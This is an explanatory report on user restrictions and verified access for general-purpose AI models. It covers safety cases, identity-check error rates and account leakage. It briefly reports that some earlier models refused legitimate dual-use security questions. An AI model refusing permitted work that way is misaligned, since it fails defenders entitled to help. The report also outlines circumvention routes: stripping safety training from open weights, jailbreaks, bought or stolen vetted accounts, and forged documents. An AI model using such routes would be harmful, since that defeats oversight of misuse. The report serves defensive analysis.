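# Restricting who may use an AI model when its uses cannot be restricted

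## Why developers restrict users when they cannot restrict tasks

A user restriction limits which people or organisations may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model, whatever they use it for. Developers restrict users when they ask for a passport before opening an account, sell only to businesses, reserve a stronger model for security researchers who have passed extra checks, or turn away customers from certain countries. Governments impose some of these limits by law.

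Developers restrict who may use a general-purpose AI model because they cannot list all its uses in advance, permit the safe ones and block the rest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. These include chatbots and agents, which plan and carry out work on their own, for example by operating a computer. A chatbot that drafts letters can usually also explain chemistry, translate contracts and look for mistakes in computer code.

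### How engineers argue that a machine is safe

In industries where a failure can kill, engineers use a safety case to justify trusting a machine. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted it. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk to other road users. Narrower claims about brakes, sensors and staff support it, and test results and records support those. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning as largely deductive. It holds if the machine behaves as specified and the engineers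 have analysed all the hazards.

Much depends on the stated setting, which for self-driving vehicles is called the operational design domain. It consists of the conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which someone has argued that it is safe. Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, first carried passengers in its driverless shuttle on public roads in California along a one-mile stretch between two of its offices in Foster City. The passengers were employees and the top speed was 35 miles per hour, as Freethink's *Zoox deploys first-of-their-kind robotaxis in California* reported. By March 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed the company to test without a safety driver in Foster City and part of San Francisco. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists the conditions: any time of day, in clear weather, light rain or fog, at up to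 40 miles per hour in Foster City and 45 in San Francisco. The approval gives no reason to expect safe driving in a snowstorm or on a street in Sacramento, because both are outside that domain.

California's current regulations, the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require a manufacturer that wants to run vehicles without a driver to describe the operational design domain in its safety case. They define a fallback for when a vehicle leaves that domain, in which a person takes over or the vehicle comes to a stable stop. This is workable because instruments can measure speed, location and rain.

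### Why a general-purpose model has no such domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that the safety of general models is intractable to evaluate because, without an operational design domain, they have too many applications and therefore too many risks. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle that might fly, float or drive. Khlaaf proposed assessing the risks of each intended use separately. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), an analysis that draws on policing, similarly argues that behaviour that is harmless in one deployment may do harm in another, so each deployment needs its own evidence.

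That advice suits a hospital or police force that buys a model for one job. It is less useful to a developer that sells general access to millions of people, because the developer does not know what the jobs are and may not even know what the model can do. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers discover a large model's abilities after training rather than designing them line by line, and that some appear only once people use the model in practice.

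Even a complete list of tasks would leave a harder problem, because many tasks are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Suppose a user gives a model the source code of a web server and asks it to find a flaw that would let an outsider take control, then to write a short program proving that the flaw is real. The person who maintains the server needs this to repair it and test the repair, but an attacker could use it to break in. The request, the code and the correct answer can be identical in both cases. The difference lies in what the person does next, usually on a machine that the developer never sees. The request need not contain any sign of harmful intent, and a user with something to hide can invent a respectable reason for asking.

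A rule about tasks therefore either denies help to defenders or gives it to every attacker who asks. Some of OpenAI's security partners found that earlier models sometimes declined their dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a similar problem for developers who try to prevent misuse by publishing only part of a system. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users then either got no text at all or found substitute code online and got everything, so no level of disclosure gave them only the good uses.

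Task limits are still useful for requests that have almost no honest use, and developers continue to apply them to those requests. They cause problems only for requests that honest people make often and for good reasons, but such requests are a large part of the work in cybersecurity and biology.

### From "safe for these tasks" to "safe in these hands"

Feakins and colleagues quote the standard definition, under which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The developer of a general-purpose model cannot specify the application but can specify part of the environment, namely who uses the model. Khlaaf's proposed scheme for describing an AI system's domain already includes users alongside the field of application, although Khlaaf included them to help assessors find hazards and did not propose vetting them.

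With the people fixed and the tasks left open, the top claim of the safety case changes. It used to be that the model is safe for the listed tasks, whoever performs them. It becomes that the model is safe enough in the hands of the listed users, whatever they ask of it. The supporting claims change as well:

- the checks admit the people whom the developer means to admit;
- few of those people want to do harm;
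- access stays with them and does not pass to anyone else;
- the developer can notice and remove those who turn out badly.

The evidence for deciding who may use a model has to come from documents, employers, passwords and people's conduct, and hardly any of it concerns the model itself. How reassuring that evidence is depends on how rare malicious people were before the checks and how many of them the checks miss.

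User restrictions address misuse but do little to prevent accidents, because a model that makes up a drug dose will do so for a licensed doctor too. Feakins and colleagues therefore treat limits on who can use a model as one of several ways to reduce risk, and expect the developer to record the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. They class such limits as measures that make the consequences less severe, which seems only partly right. Keeping a would-be attacker out makes misuse less likely, but an attacker who gets in can do as much damage as before.

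The argument also assumes that the developer controls access to the model. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can require a login, watch for abuse and cancel accounts. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it loses these powers over every downloaded copy. It also can't stop others from removing the model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, using less than $200 of computing. User restrictions therefore work only for hosted models, and only as long as no equally capable model is free to download.

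### Four ways to draw the line

The least demanding restriction admits anyone who can prove they are a real, particular person. Its purpose is mainly to let the developer find users again, rather than to choose among them. Toh and Jain give this as the purpose of registration and identity checks in the middle tier of their scheme, where someone identifiable should be accountable for each use of a capable system and the operator should be able to intervene.

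Developers can admit users based on their profession, such as security research, or on the project they want to use the model for. In an early example from Shevlane, a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis could try to remove medicine from the training data, or it could vet users and deny access to those who plan to diagnose. A profession is often easier to verify than a purpose, because it can be checked against licences, employers and published work, while a purpose may be only a sentence in an application form. Toh and Jain name their tiers after purposes, from learning to frontier work, but they do not let a declared purpose lower the tier that a system's capability requires. This is prudent, because a developer could otherwise open a dangerous system to everyone by describing it as educational.

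Developers can also restrict access by organisation. They examine a company, university or public agency once, and let it decide which of its staff may log in. One check then covers hundreds of people, but the developer has to rely on the organisation's hiring and security. The organisation may also build the model into a product, and the end users may then be members of the public whom nobody has examined.

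Developers who restrict access by nationality or location are mostly targeting states, and they exclude individuals only as citizens or residents of those states. The two criteria exclude different people. A citizen of an excluded country who lives in Paris is barred by nationality but not by location, and the reverse is true of a French tourist in that country. A passport shows nationality, while a network address shows only roughly where a computer is. Of the four kinds of restriction, this one is the crudest guide to a person's conduct, because nearly everyone it excludes has no wish to harm anybody.

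### Identity, entitlement and intent

Shevlane compares government rules on access to AI with the ban on selling alcohol to minors. The comparison helps separate identity, entitlement and intent, which people often confuse. A shop assistant can check a customer's identity against the photograph on a driving licence, and the date of birth settles whether the customer is legally entitled to buy alcohol. The licence doesn't show intent, such as whether the customer plans to pass the bottle to a fifteen-year-old waiting outside.

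The four restrictions rest on different mixtures of evidence about these questions.

| Line drawn by | Who is this? | What may they have? | What do they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven identity | An official document, often with a live photograph | The same access as everyone else who passes | No evidence, though the risk of being traced may deter |
| Profession or purpose | Usually a document as well | A licence, an employer or a record of past work | Mainly the applicant's own account |
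| Organisation | Company records; the staff may be known only to their employer | An approval or contract with the organisation | A guess from its business and reputation |
| Nationality or location | A passport, or only a network address | Whatever the rule for that country allows | A presumption about the country |

Intent is harder to verify than identity or entitlement because no document proves it. A criminal with a genuine passport will pass an identity check, and a qualified security researcher may sell software flaws to thieves. A self-taught student who repairs free software as a volunteer may have good intentions but no credential to prove them. When a company describes its users as "verified", it has normally established their identity and sometimes their entitlement, but very little about their intent.

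A user's identity stays the same for life, but their entitlement to use the model can end when they leave a job, and their intent can change within hours. Developers mostly learn about intent after granting access, from what people do with the model. OpenAI's plan, as Axios describes it, therefore combines identity verification with monitoring.

### From structured access to verified users

The idea is older than the present programmes. Shevlane used the term "structured access" for arrangements in which people use a model through an interface that the developer controls, without receiving a copy they could alter. He considered GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered from 2020, an early example.

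OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 were still mainly about tasks. The company treated some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots, but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. In effect, OpenAI gave a general model an operational design domain one application at a time. This did not last as a general method. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot for the public.

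Shevlane had also suggested restricting people, either by admitting only those unlikely to misuse a model or by offering different tiers to different kinds of user. He anticipated the objection that this gives developers a great deal of power, since they have a commercial interest in whom they admit. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone a copy would let each person use the technology but give them no say over how others use it. Toh and Jain go further and want regulators, not developers, to administer the tiers.

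In 2025 a proposal for "differential access" in cybersecurity gave user restrictions a second aim, which was to put strong tools in defenders' hands as well as keep attackers out. The reasoning was that attackers will obtain similar capabilities anyway, from open models or by theft, so withholding a model from everyone would leave defenders worse off. Under the proposal, developers would promote weaker capabilities widely, manage access to stronger ones, and limit the most dangerous to a select few. The choice of approach would depend on how securely a defender could handle the tool and how much others relied on that defender. These two qualities do not always go together. Many people rely on a hospital, for example, but it may have almost no security staff.

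The large laboratories adopted this approach in earnest in 2026. Axios reported that in April OpenAI shifted its emphasis from restricting what its models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and to give the most thoroughly checked users a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced a similar risk with its Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. It restricted access much more tightly, to about 40 organisations.

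## What a safety case can claim from a restricted user population

A developer can use its own records to confirm that everyone with an account has passed a check, but not that very few of the model's current users will do serious harm with it. Each of the four claims behind a user restriction therefore needs its own evidence.

### Four claims that a developer can test

The check should be judged by its detection rate, the share of malicious applicants it turns away. Developers can't work this out from their refusals, because they don't know how many malicious applicants got through. They need test applicants who try to get in with forged documents, borrowed identities or invented research projects. If the check stops 29 out of 29 such attempts, the developer can be about 95% confident that it stops at least 90% of attempts of that kind. To claim 99% with the same confidence, it would have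 to stop 299 out of 299. The result covers only the methods the testers tried, so a test with forged passports doesn't show whether the check would stop a malicious applicant with a genuine passport and a clean record.

After approval, accounts have to stay with the people who passed. The evidence for this includes how many accounts show logins from unfamiliar devices or from several countries at once, how many are for sale, and whether an account that an investigator buys still works a week later.

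The safety case also depends on admitted users using the model responsibly. A developer can monitor their requests over months and investigate anything suspicious, but finding no misuse is weak evidence that they won't misuse the model if serious misuse is rare or the monitoring misses it. A larger group is also more likely to include at least one person who would misuse it.

The last claim is that the developer catches lapses in time. The developer can test this by having staff misuse vetted accounts and measuring how long it takes to cut those accounts off. The required speed depends on the harm. A response within a week may stop a plot that needs months of laboratory work, but it would come too late to stop someone who can break into a server in an afternoon.

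A strong result on one claim can make up for a weak result on another only if the two claims fail independently, and often they don't. For example, someone who steals a real security researcher's account doesn't have to pass a check, and their requests look much like the researcher's earlier ones.

### How many malicious users pass the check

Suppose that N people apply and that a share m of them is malicious. This share is the base rate. The check detects a share s of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses a share f of the legitimate ones, which is its false-rejection rate. Then:

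- malicious users admitted = N·m·(1−s)
- legitimate users refused = N·(1−m)·f

In this example, with purely illustrative inputs, 100,000 people apply, 1 in 10,000 of them is malicious, and the check refuses 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of legitimate ones. Ten applicants are malicious, and one of them gets in. The check also refuses about 5,000 legitimate people, so only about 1 in 560 of those refused is malicious. A refusal on its own is therefore very poor grounds for treating someone as a suspect.

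The base rate of malicious applicants is the input that developers know least about. If 1 in 1,000 applicants were malicious, ten would get in instead of one, even with the same check. The rate may also be higher among applicants than in the general public, because a model with a reputation for breaking into computers will attract people who want to do that.

### Why leaked accounts can matter more

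These formulas cover only the approval step. In the example, the developer approves about 95,000 people. If 1 in 1,000 of their accounts is later sold, shared or stolen, about 95 accounts end up with people who never passed the check.

Not all of those people are malicious. Some only want a cheaper subscription, or live in a country that the developer excludes. Let q be the share of recipients who are malicious, A the number of people admitted and l the share of accounts that leak. The number of malicious people with access is then:

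N·m·(1−s) + A·l·q

People who receive leaked accounts seem more likely to be malicious than ordinary applicants, because someone who expects the check to refuse them has an obvious reason to look for another person's account. If the two groups were equally likely to be malicious, leaked accounts would add only about 0.01 malicious users. Once slightly more than 1 in 100 recipients is malicious, leaked accounts let in more malicious users than the check wrongly approves. If 1 in 10 is malicious, leaked accounts let in between nine and ten malicious users, slightly more than the nine the check kept out.

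The table uses that last figure to compare two improvements the developer could make. One is a stricter check, which raises the detection rate to 0.99 but doubles the false-rejection rate to 0.10. The other keeps the same check and halves the leakage. The numbers are averages, so they include fractions of a person.

| | Malicious users who pass the check | Malicious users of leaked accounts | Total | Legitimate applicants refused |
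|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 9.5 | 10.5 | about 5,000 |
| Stricter check | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | about 10,000 |
| Half the leakage | 1.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | about 5,000 |

With these inputs, the stricter check shuts out another 5,000 legitimate people and removes fewer than two malicious ones. Halving the leakage removes almost five malicious people without refusing anyone else, although measures against leakage have drawbacks, such as extra login steps. Other inputs would give different results. For example, if a programme admits 40 organisations the developer knows well, leaks may be rare enough that the initial choice of whom to admit matters most.

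### Repeated applications

A malicious applicant whom the check refuses can try again. If the tries are independent, the chance of getting in at least once in k tries is 1−s^k, where s is the detection rate. With a detection rate of 0.9, this chance is 10% for one try, about 52% for seven and about 90% for 22. If all ten malicious applicants in the example tried seven times, about five would get in.

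Real tries are not independent. The developer may recognise a face, passport, device or payment card from an earlier refusal, which makes later tries harder. The average can also hide differences between people. Suppose nine of the ten malicious applicants could never produce a convincing employer, while the tenth really is a security researcher. The check then stops the nine however often they apply, and the average chance of getting in stays at 10%. But applicants learn from refusals, especially if the developer explains them, and a group can send a different person each time. The formula is therefore useful for seeing how much depends on recognising people who come back, but it is a poor forecast of how many will get in.

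A ban on second applications would solve part of this, but it would mostly affect the 5,000 legitimate applicants rather than the nine malicious ones. Many legitimate applicants would pass if they reapplied with a clearer photograph or a letter from an employer.

### The attacker's cheapest route

Unlike brakes, which wear out and fail by chance, attackers can choose the easiest way past a restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 200 hours to get a forged identity past the check and 40 hours to find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's refusals, but only two hours and $100 to buy a vetted account. The safety case can then claim only that the restriction makes an attacker spend two hours and $100, and making the identity check twice as hard to pass would not change that.

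A developer therefore has to list every route it can think of, including using a similar model from someone else, estimate how much effort each would take, and base its claim on the easiest.

The cheapest way around an identity check depends on the attacker. Novices acting alone have little money and few criminal contacts, so a check may well deter them, unless accounts are easy to buy. Organised criminals may already hold stolen identities, can register companies, and can spread the cost over hundreds of attacks. A check hardly hinders a state, which can issue genuine passports in false names, get an agent hired by an approved company, or break into that company's network. A state may also gain less from the model, because it can employ experts. A claim that a check keeps out malicious users therefore means little unless the developer specifies which of these attackers it covers.

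OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the first model that the company rated "Critical" for its cybersecurity abilities, describes several such routes. Attackers could steal trusted users' accounts, make repeated attempts, or spread an attack over several accounts so that each request looks acceptable by itself. Vetted users could also go beyond the work the company approved. For biological and chemical weapons, the company separately considers lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders.

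### A worked safety case that includes access checks

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to help cause the harm in question. Once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer needs a control case, which relies on safeguards. Any argument from a restricted user population is a control case.

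*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out a control case for a hypothetical developer. Its top claim is that an AI assistant does not increase a certain class of risk above a threshold, such as a number of expected deaths per year. Three claims support it: the assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one path to harm; with the safeguards in place, the added risk on that path stays below the threshold; and the safeguards will remain in place.

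The calculation rests on time. People who want to cause harm will spend only so long on it, and safeguards make each attempt take longer. The yearly risk is:

R = a·D·∫ p(t)·g(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and g(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, then compares the difference, called the uplift, with the threshold.

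Safeguards change p(t) by delaying success. A novice who makes Q requests a day and needs r of them answered takes r/Q days with an unprotected model and r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards, where E(r) is the time lost in getting r requests past the safeguards. The novice reaches the same chance of success later, and by then many people will have given up.

The inputs come from three sources. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, people's patience and the chance of success without AI. Tests of the unprotected model help the experts estimate how much the model would improve that chance and how many requests a novice would make. The lost time E(r) comes from a red team, people the developer pays to get past the safeguards.

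In this scheme, Clymer and colleagues use know-your-customer (KYC) checks only to make it hard for users banned for repeated suspicious requests to open new accounts. They don't count the checks as turning malicious people away beforehand, since the calculation uses the same number of attempts per year with or without them. An appendix mentions admitting only some groups, such as university virologists who pass a KYC check, but the calculation has no term for this.

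To measure how much a ban slows an attacker, the developer runs two tests. In the main one, it tells red-team testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time instead of banning them. In the other, a different red team looks for ways around the KYC checks to determine the size of that penalty. Because those testers can't break the law, experts estimate how well illegal methods would work.

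An invented example shows how much depends on that penalty. Suppose the developer bans a novice ten times before the novice has all the answers. If it takes 15 hours to get each new account past the check, the bans add 150 hours, which may be enough to make most people stop. If it takes an hour to buy a replacement account, the bans add only ten hours and the safeguard is nearly useless. Buying stolen or borrowed accounts may be the easiest route, but it is often illegal, so the safety case relies on judgement instead of a test for that route. Clymer and colleagues say that the developer needs to test a given set of KYC checks only once. That seems insufficient, because the price of accounts can fall while the checks stay the same.

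The model makes six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some of them are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative:

- nobody succeeds in less than two weeks;
- the number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year;
- attempts are independent of each other;
- the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes;
- novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards;
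- they aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

Two of the model's assumptions fit user restrictions badly. Attempts are not independent if one seller supplies accounts to many attackers. A person who has shown a passport may also fear arrest, so time is not the only thing that counts. The first problem makes the model too optimistic, the second makes it too pessimistic, and there is no way to tell which error is larger.

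The safety case also covers only novices, whom it defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so it offers no assurance about organised criminals or states. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is useful here mainly because it requires a developer to quantify how much trouble a ban causes.

Its timing would also need to change for cyberattacks. The hypothetical developer allows itself a month to repair a failed safeguard. In a simulation with example inputs, risk took three months to cross the threshold after someone released a jailbreak that worked on almost any request, so a month was fast enough. The simulation assumes slow projects, and Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too long if harm could follow within days. Harm can now follow that quickly. In tests by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra found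 unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and turned one into a working attack within 12 hours, with almost no human help. A month would therefore be far too long for a developer to take to notice a stolen account.

### What developers offer as evidence

Regulators already accept vetting as a safeguard. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists initially limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. Evidence that such vetting works is harder to find.

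The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets out three claims that could support a release despite malicious users. "Robustness" means that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model. "Usage monitoring" means that the company stops them before they do too much harm. "Trust-based access" means that the people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm. The framework requires at least one of these claims for each plausible known route to severe harm, so trust in the users could in principle be the only defence on some routes.

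OpenAI also lists tests for each claim and describes them as illustrative. It lists several for robustness and monitoring, such as measuring how often red teams succeed and how many accounts they can open without detection. It lists only one for trust-based access, which is to release the model to gradually wider groups and watch for abuse.

A gradual release is sensible, but it provides little evidence about rare malicious users. In the example above, one of the 95,000 people who passed the check was malicious. A first release to 1,000 of them, picked at random, would have about a 1% chance of including that person, so a trial without incidents would be likely whether or not the check worked. The first users may also be the customers the company knows best, who would reveal even less about the strangers who come later. The company would learn more from test applicants with false stories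 or from attempts to buy vetted accounts.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra has the same gap. OpenAI reports that the model scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to the most dangerous biology prompts, but the card describes the programmes for vetted users without giving an error rate for the vetting. The card summarises a longer internal report, so OpenAI may have unpublished figures.

Other companies have published little more. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 25% for proving that its safeguards against misuse are good enough for its own thresholds, or above 10% for setting a measurable target for those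 safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. OpenAI scored 75% for describing its targets in words, and Stelling and colleagues credited it for including trust-based access among them.

These scores rate safeguards against misuse as a group, so they don't isolate access checks. They also measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with good vetting and a vague policy would score badly. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Still, a safety case has to persuade people outside the company, who can't weigh evidence they haven't seen.

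Stelling and colleagues found that only OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, described any process for outsiders to verify safeguards against misuse, and both left it to their own discretion. Access checks would be among the easier safeguards for an outsider to test. An independent firm could submit false applications, try to buy vetted accounts, and publish how often it succeeded, without access to the model's internals.

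## How identity and business checks work and how they fail

AI developers publish little about how well their access checks work, but independent laboratories have tested the kinds of software that developers buy to inspect documents, match faces and distinguish a live person from a picture. There is much less evidence about checks on businesses. Those checks also end with a check on a person, because someone has to apply on the company's behalf.

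### A personal check, step by step

Anthropic checks some Claude users through Persona, a company that sells identity verification to many industries. It may ask users to verify their identity when they open certain features or during routine checks. When the programme began, a spokesperson said that it applied to a small number of cases in which activity looked fraudulent or abusive, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Misuse is more common among suspicious accounts than among applicants as a whole, so a failed check on a suspicious account is better evidence of a problem, but the user has already had some access by then.

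The user first photographs an identity document. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic accepts an original passport, driving licence or national identity card from most countries if it has a photograph and is legible, undamaged and in date. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots, scans, mobile driving licences, temporary paper documents, and cards from universities, employers or banks.

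Software then tests whether the document is genuine. It can look for signs of alteration, compare the printed details with those in the barcode, and check that the document number has the right format. A more thorough check also looks up the details in official records. *Identity Verification* (Cruz Cain, 2026), testimony to the US Congress from its audit office, gives the example of an applicant called John Smith. Records can show which of thousands of John Smiths the applicant claims to be, but the applicant may not be John Smith at all.

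The selfie is meant to show that the document belongs to the person presenting it. Liveness detection looks for evidence that a real person is in front of the camera, and face-matching software compares the selfie with the photograph on the document. Anthropic says users may have to take a selfie, so some may only have to show a document.

Many checks also search watchlists for the applicant's name. Persona sells a search of sanctions lists, other watchlists and news reports of wrongdoing, and lets each customer decide how closely a name must match. A loose setting flags innocent people with similar names, while a strict one may miss a listed person whose name is spelled differently. Anthropic's instructions do not mention this search.

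An applicant who fails can try again several times, and Anthropic says that a better photograph or a different document solves most problems. If those attempts fail, the applicant can ask the company to review the case. A user who passes can still be banned. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed some reasons, including being under 18 and opening the account in an unsupported location. Banned users can appeal through a separate form.

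Persona collects and holds the document images and selfies. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long Persona keeps them, and can view a record when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems or train models on them, but will disclose verification data when a valid legal process requires it. Some users have objected to giving Persona their documents at all.

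### Checking a business

A developer can look a company up in an official register, but it also needs to know who owns or controls the company and whether the applicant is authorised to act for it. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, along with the applicant's photo ID.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out a similar procedure for organisations that want certain products or models. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software use a model.) The applicant gives its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, a registered or operating address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official registers and screen the organisation for legal and other risks. It also asks for accurate information about what the organisation does or how it intends to use the model.

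OpenAI may ask applicants to prove they have authority to complete the check. Company names and registration numbers are often public, so without that proof a stranger could apply in the name of a respectable firm.

A full know-your-customer check on a business also identifies its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, sometimes through a chain of other companies. Without this step, a developer could approve a company whose owner it would have refused as an individual. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's instructions mention beneficial owners, although OpenAI's risk screening may cover them.

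OpenAI also now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block access for anyone who attempts more. The original rule, from April 2025, allowed each ID to verify one organisation every 90 days, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported, so one person could verify about four a year. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* expected that tying each developer to one organisation would help OpenAI vet organisations. The limit should also make banned accounts harder to replace, since each new one needs another person. It inconveniences people such as consultants, who may work for several clients.

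Applicants have little recourse if OpenAI turns them down. Its staff cannot manually override a result or give further details about a decision, and only some applicants can retry or appeal. Those who fail keep the access they already had.

### How much assurance a check gives

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a scale for identity checks in its guideline SP 800-63-4, which federal agencies must follow and other organisations may. The volume on identity checks, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), defines the scale's three identity assurance levels (IALs).

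| Level | Evidence the applicant needs | Where the check takes place | Attacks it is designed to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, of "fair" strength or better | Online or in person | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities, use of leaked personal details |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong piece, two strong pieces, or one superior piece | Online or in person | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery and theft of documents |
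| IAL3 | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the provider keeps | In person, or at a supervised kiosk | Also advanced forgery and more skilful deception |

Fair evidence includes a bank or phone account whose provider had to identify the customer. Strong evidence, such as a driving licence, has a photograph or other biometric and comes from an issuer under public oversight. Superior evidence also contains data cryptographically signed by the issuer, so software can detect any change. If nobody checks the signature, the document counts only as strong.

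A photograph of one passport or licence, with a selfie, is therefore enough evidence for IAL1 but not for IAL2. To reach IAL2, the provider would have to check a second document or read the passport's chip and verify the signature. Even for IAL1, NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* requires the provider to confirm the applicant's details, including a government identifier, with an authoritative or credible source. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says that its check on individuals does this. The steps they describe support a claim of IAL1 at most, although Persona may take other steps that they don't describe.

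Both companies refuse mobile driving licences, even though NIST ranks cryptographically signed evidence highest. The refusal makes sense for a check that relies on photographs, because a picture of a phone screen is easy to fake, but it also excludes signed evidence that would be much harder to forge.

The levels are easy to misread because NIST has changed them. Cruz Cain's testimony describes the 2017 edition, in which IAL1 required no evidence of identity. The levels apply only to people, so a business check cannot be assigned one.

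A check that meets IAL2 can still let impostors through. Cruz Cain testified that Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, brought its checks into line with NIST's guidelines in October 2024. By May 2025, the service had learned of suspected fraudulent accounts that had passed its IAL2 process. Its anti-fraud team investigated all of them and found signs of fraud. The testimony doesn't give the number of accounts, so it doesn't show how often the process fails.

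### What independent tests found

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* set maximum error rates for each part of an online check.

| Part of the check | Wrong acceptances | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Document inspection | 10% of false documents | 10% of genuine documents |
| Liveness detection | Under 7% of attacks | No limit |
| Face matching | 1 in 10,000 comparisons of different people | 1 in 100 comparisons of the same person |

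The limits are much looser for documents than for faces. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found in its tests that products differ in the same way.

In its first round of document tests, DHS tried 12 systems on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake state-issued cards. It did not publish detailed results but recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, a figure NIST adopted, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. In 2025, DHS tested seven systems on cards from Maryland and California and on forgeries from a federal investigators' laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that only one met the minimum standards for both refusing genuine cards and accepting forgeries. The system that refused the fewest genuine cards, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of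 the forgeries. Another refused more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted over 10% of the forgeries.

Cards from two states are a narrow sample, and an AI developer may have to inspect documents from most of the world. The results could be worse for documents that the software has rarely processed.

Face matching did better. DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all its minimum standards and five also met its stricter goals, but three failed to recognise the right person more than half the time. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that, for the median system, wrong matches were 11 times as common when the impostor resembled the document's owner in characteristics such as age and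 sex. Only seven systems kept such errors to an acceptable level. Shufti, a vendor that met all the stricter goals, counted 50 wrong matches in 250,000 of these harder comparisons, or one in 5,000. Testing only with random strangers therefore exaggerates the protection against deliberate fraud.

Results for liveness detection fell in between. DHS tested six "active" systems, which require the user to do something, and 12 "passive" ones, which don't. Four of the 18 met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, according to figures in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real users. The best passive system let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users.

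Liveness detection and face matching help against someone who uses another person's document. An applicant whose forged document carries their own photograph will pass both checks, because they are a live person who matches it. Only the document inspection can then stop them, and it did worst in the tests.

### Genuine users whom the checks refuse

The DHS tests examined the parts of a check separately, while *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five complete commercial products. The US General Services Administration, which runs Login.gov, recruited 3,991 people across the country to try each product once on their own phones. Every refusal was a mistake, because participants photographed their own ID cards and faces.

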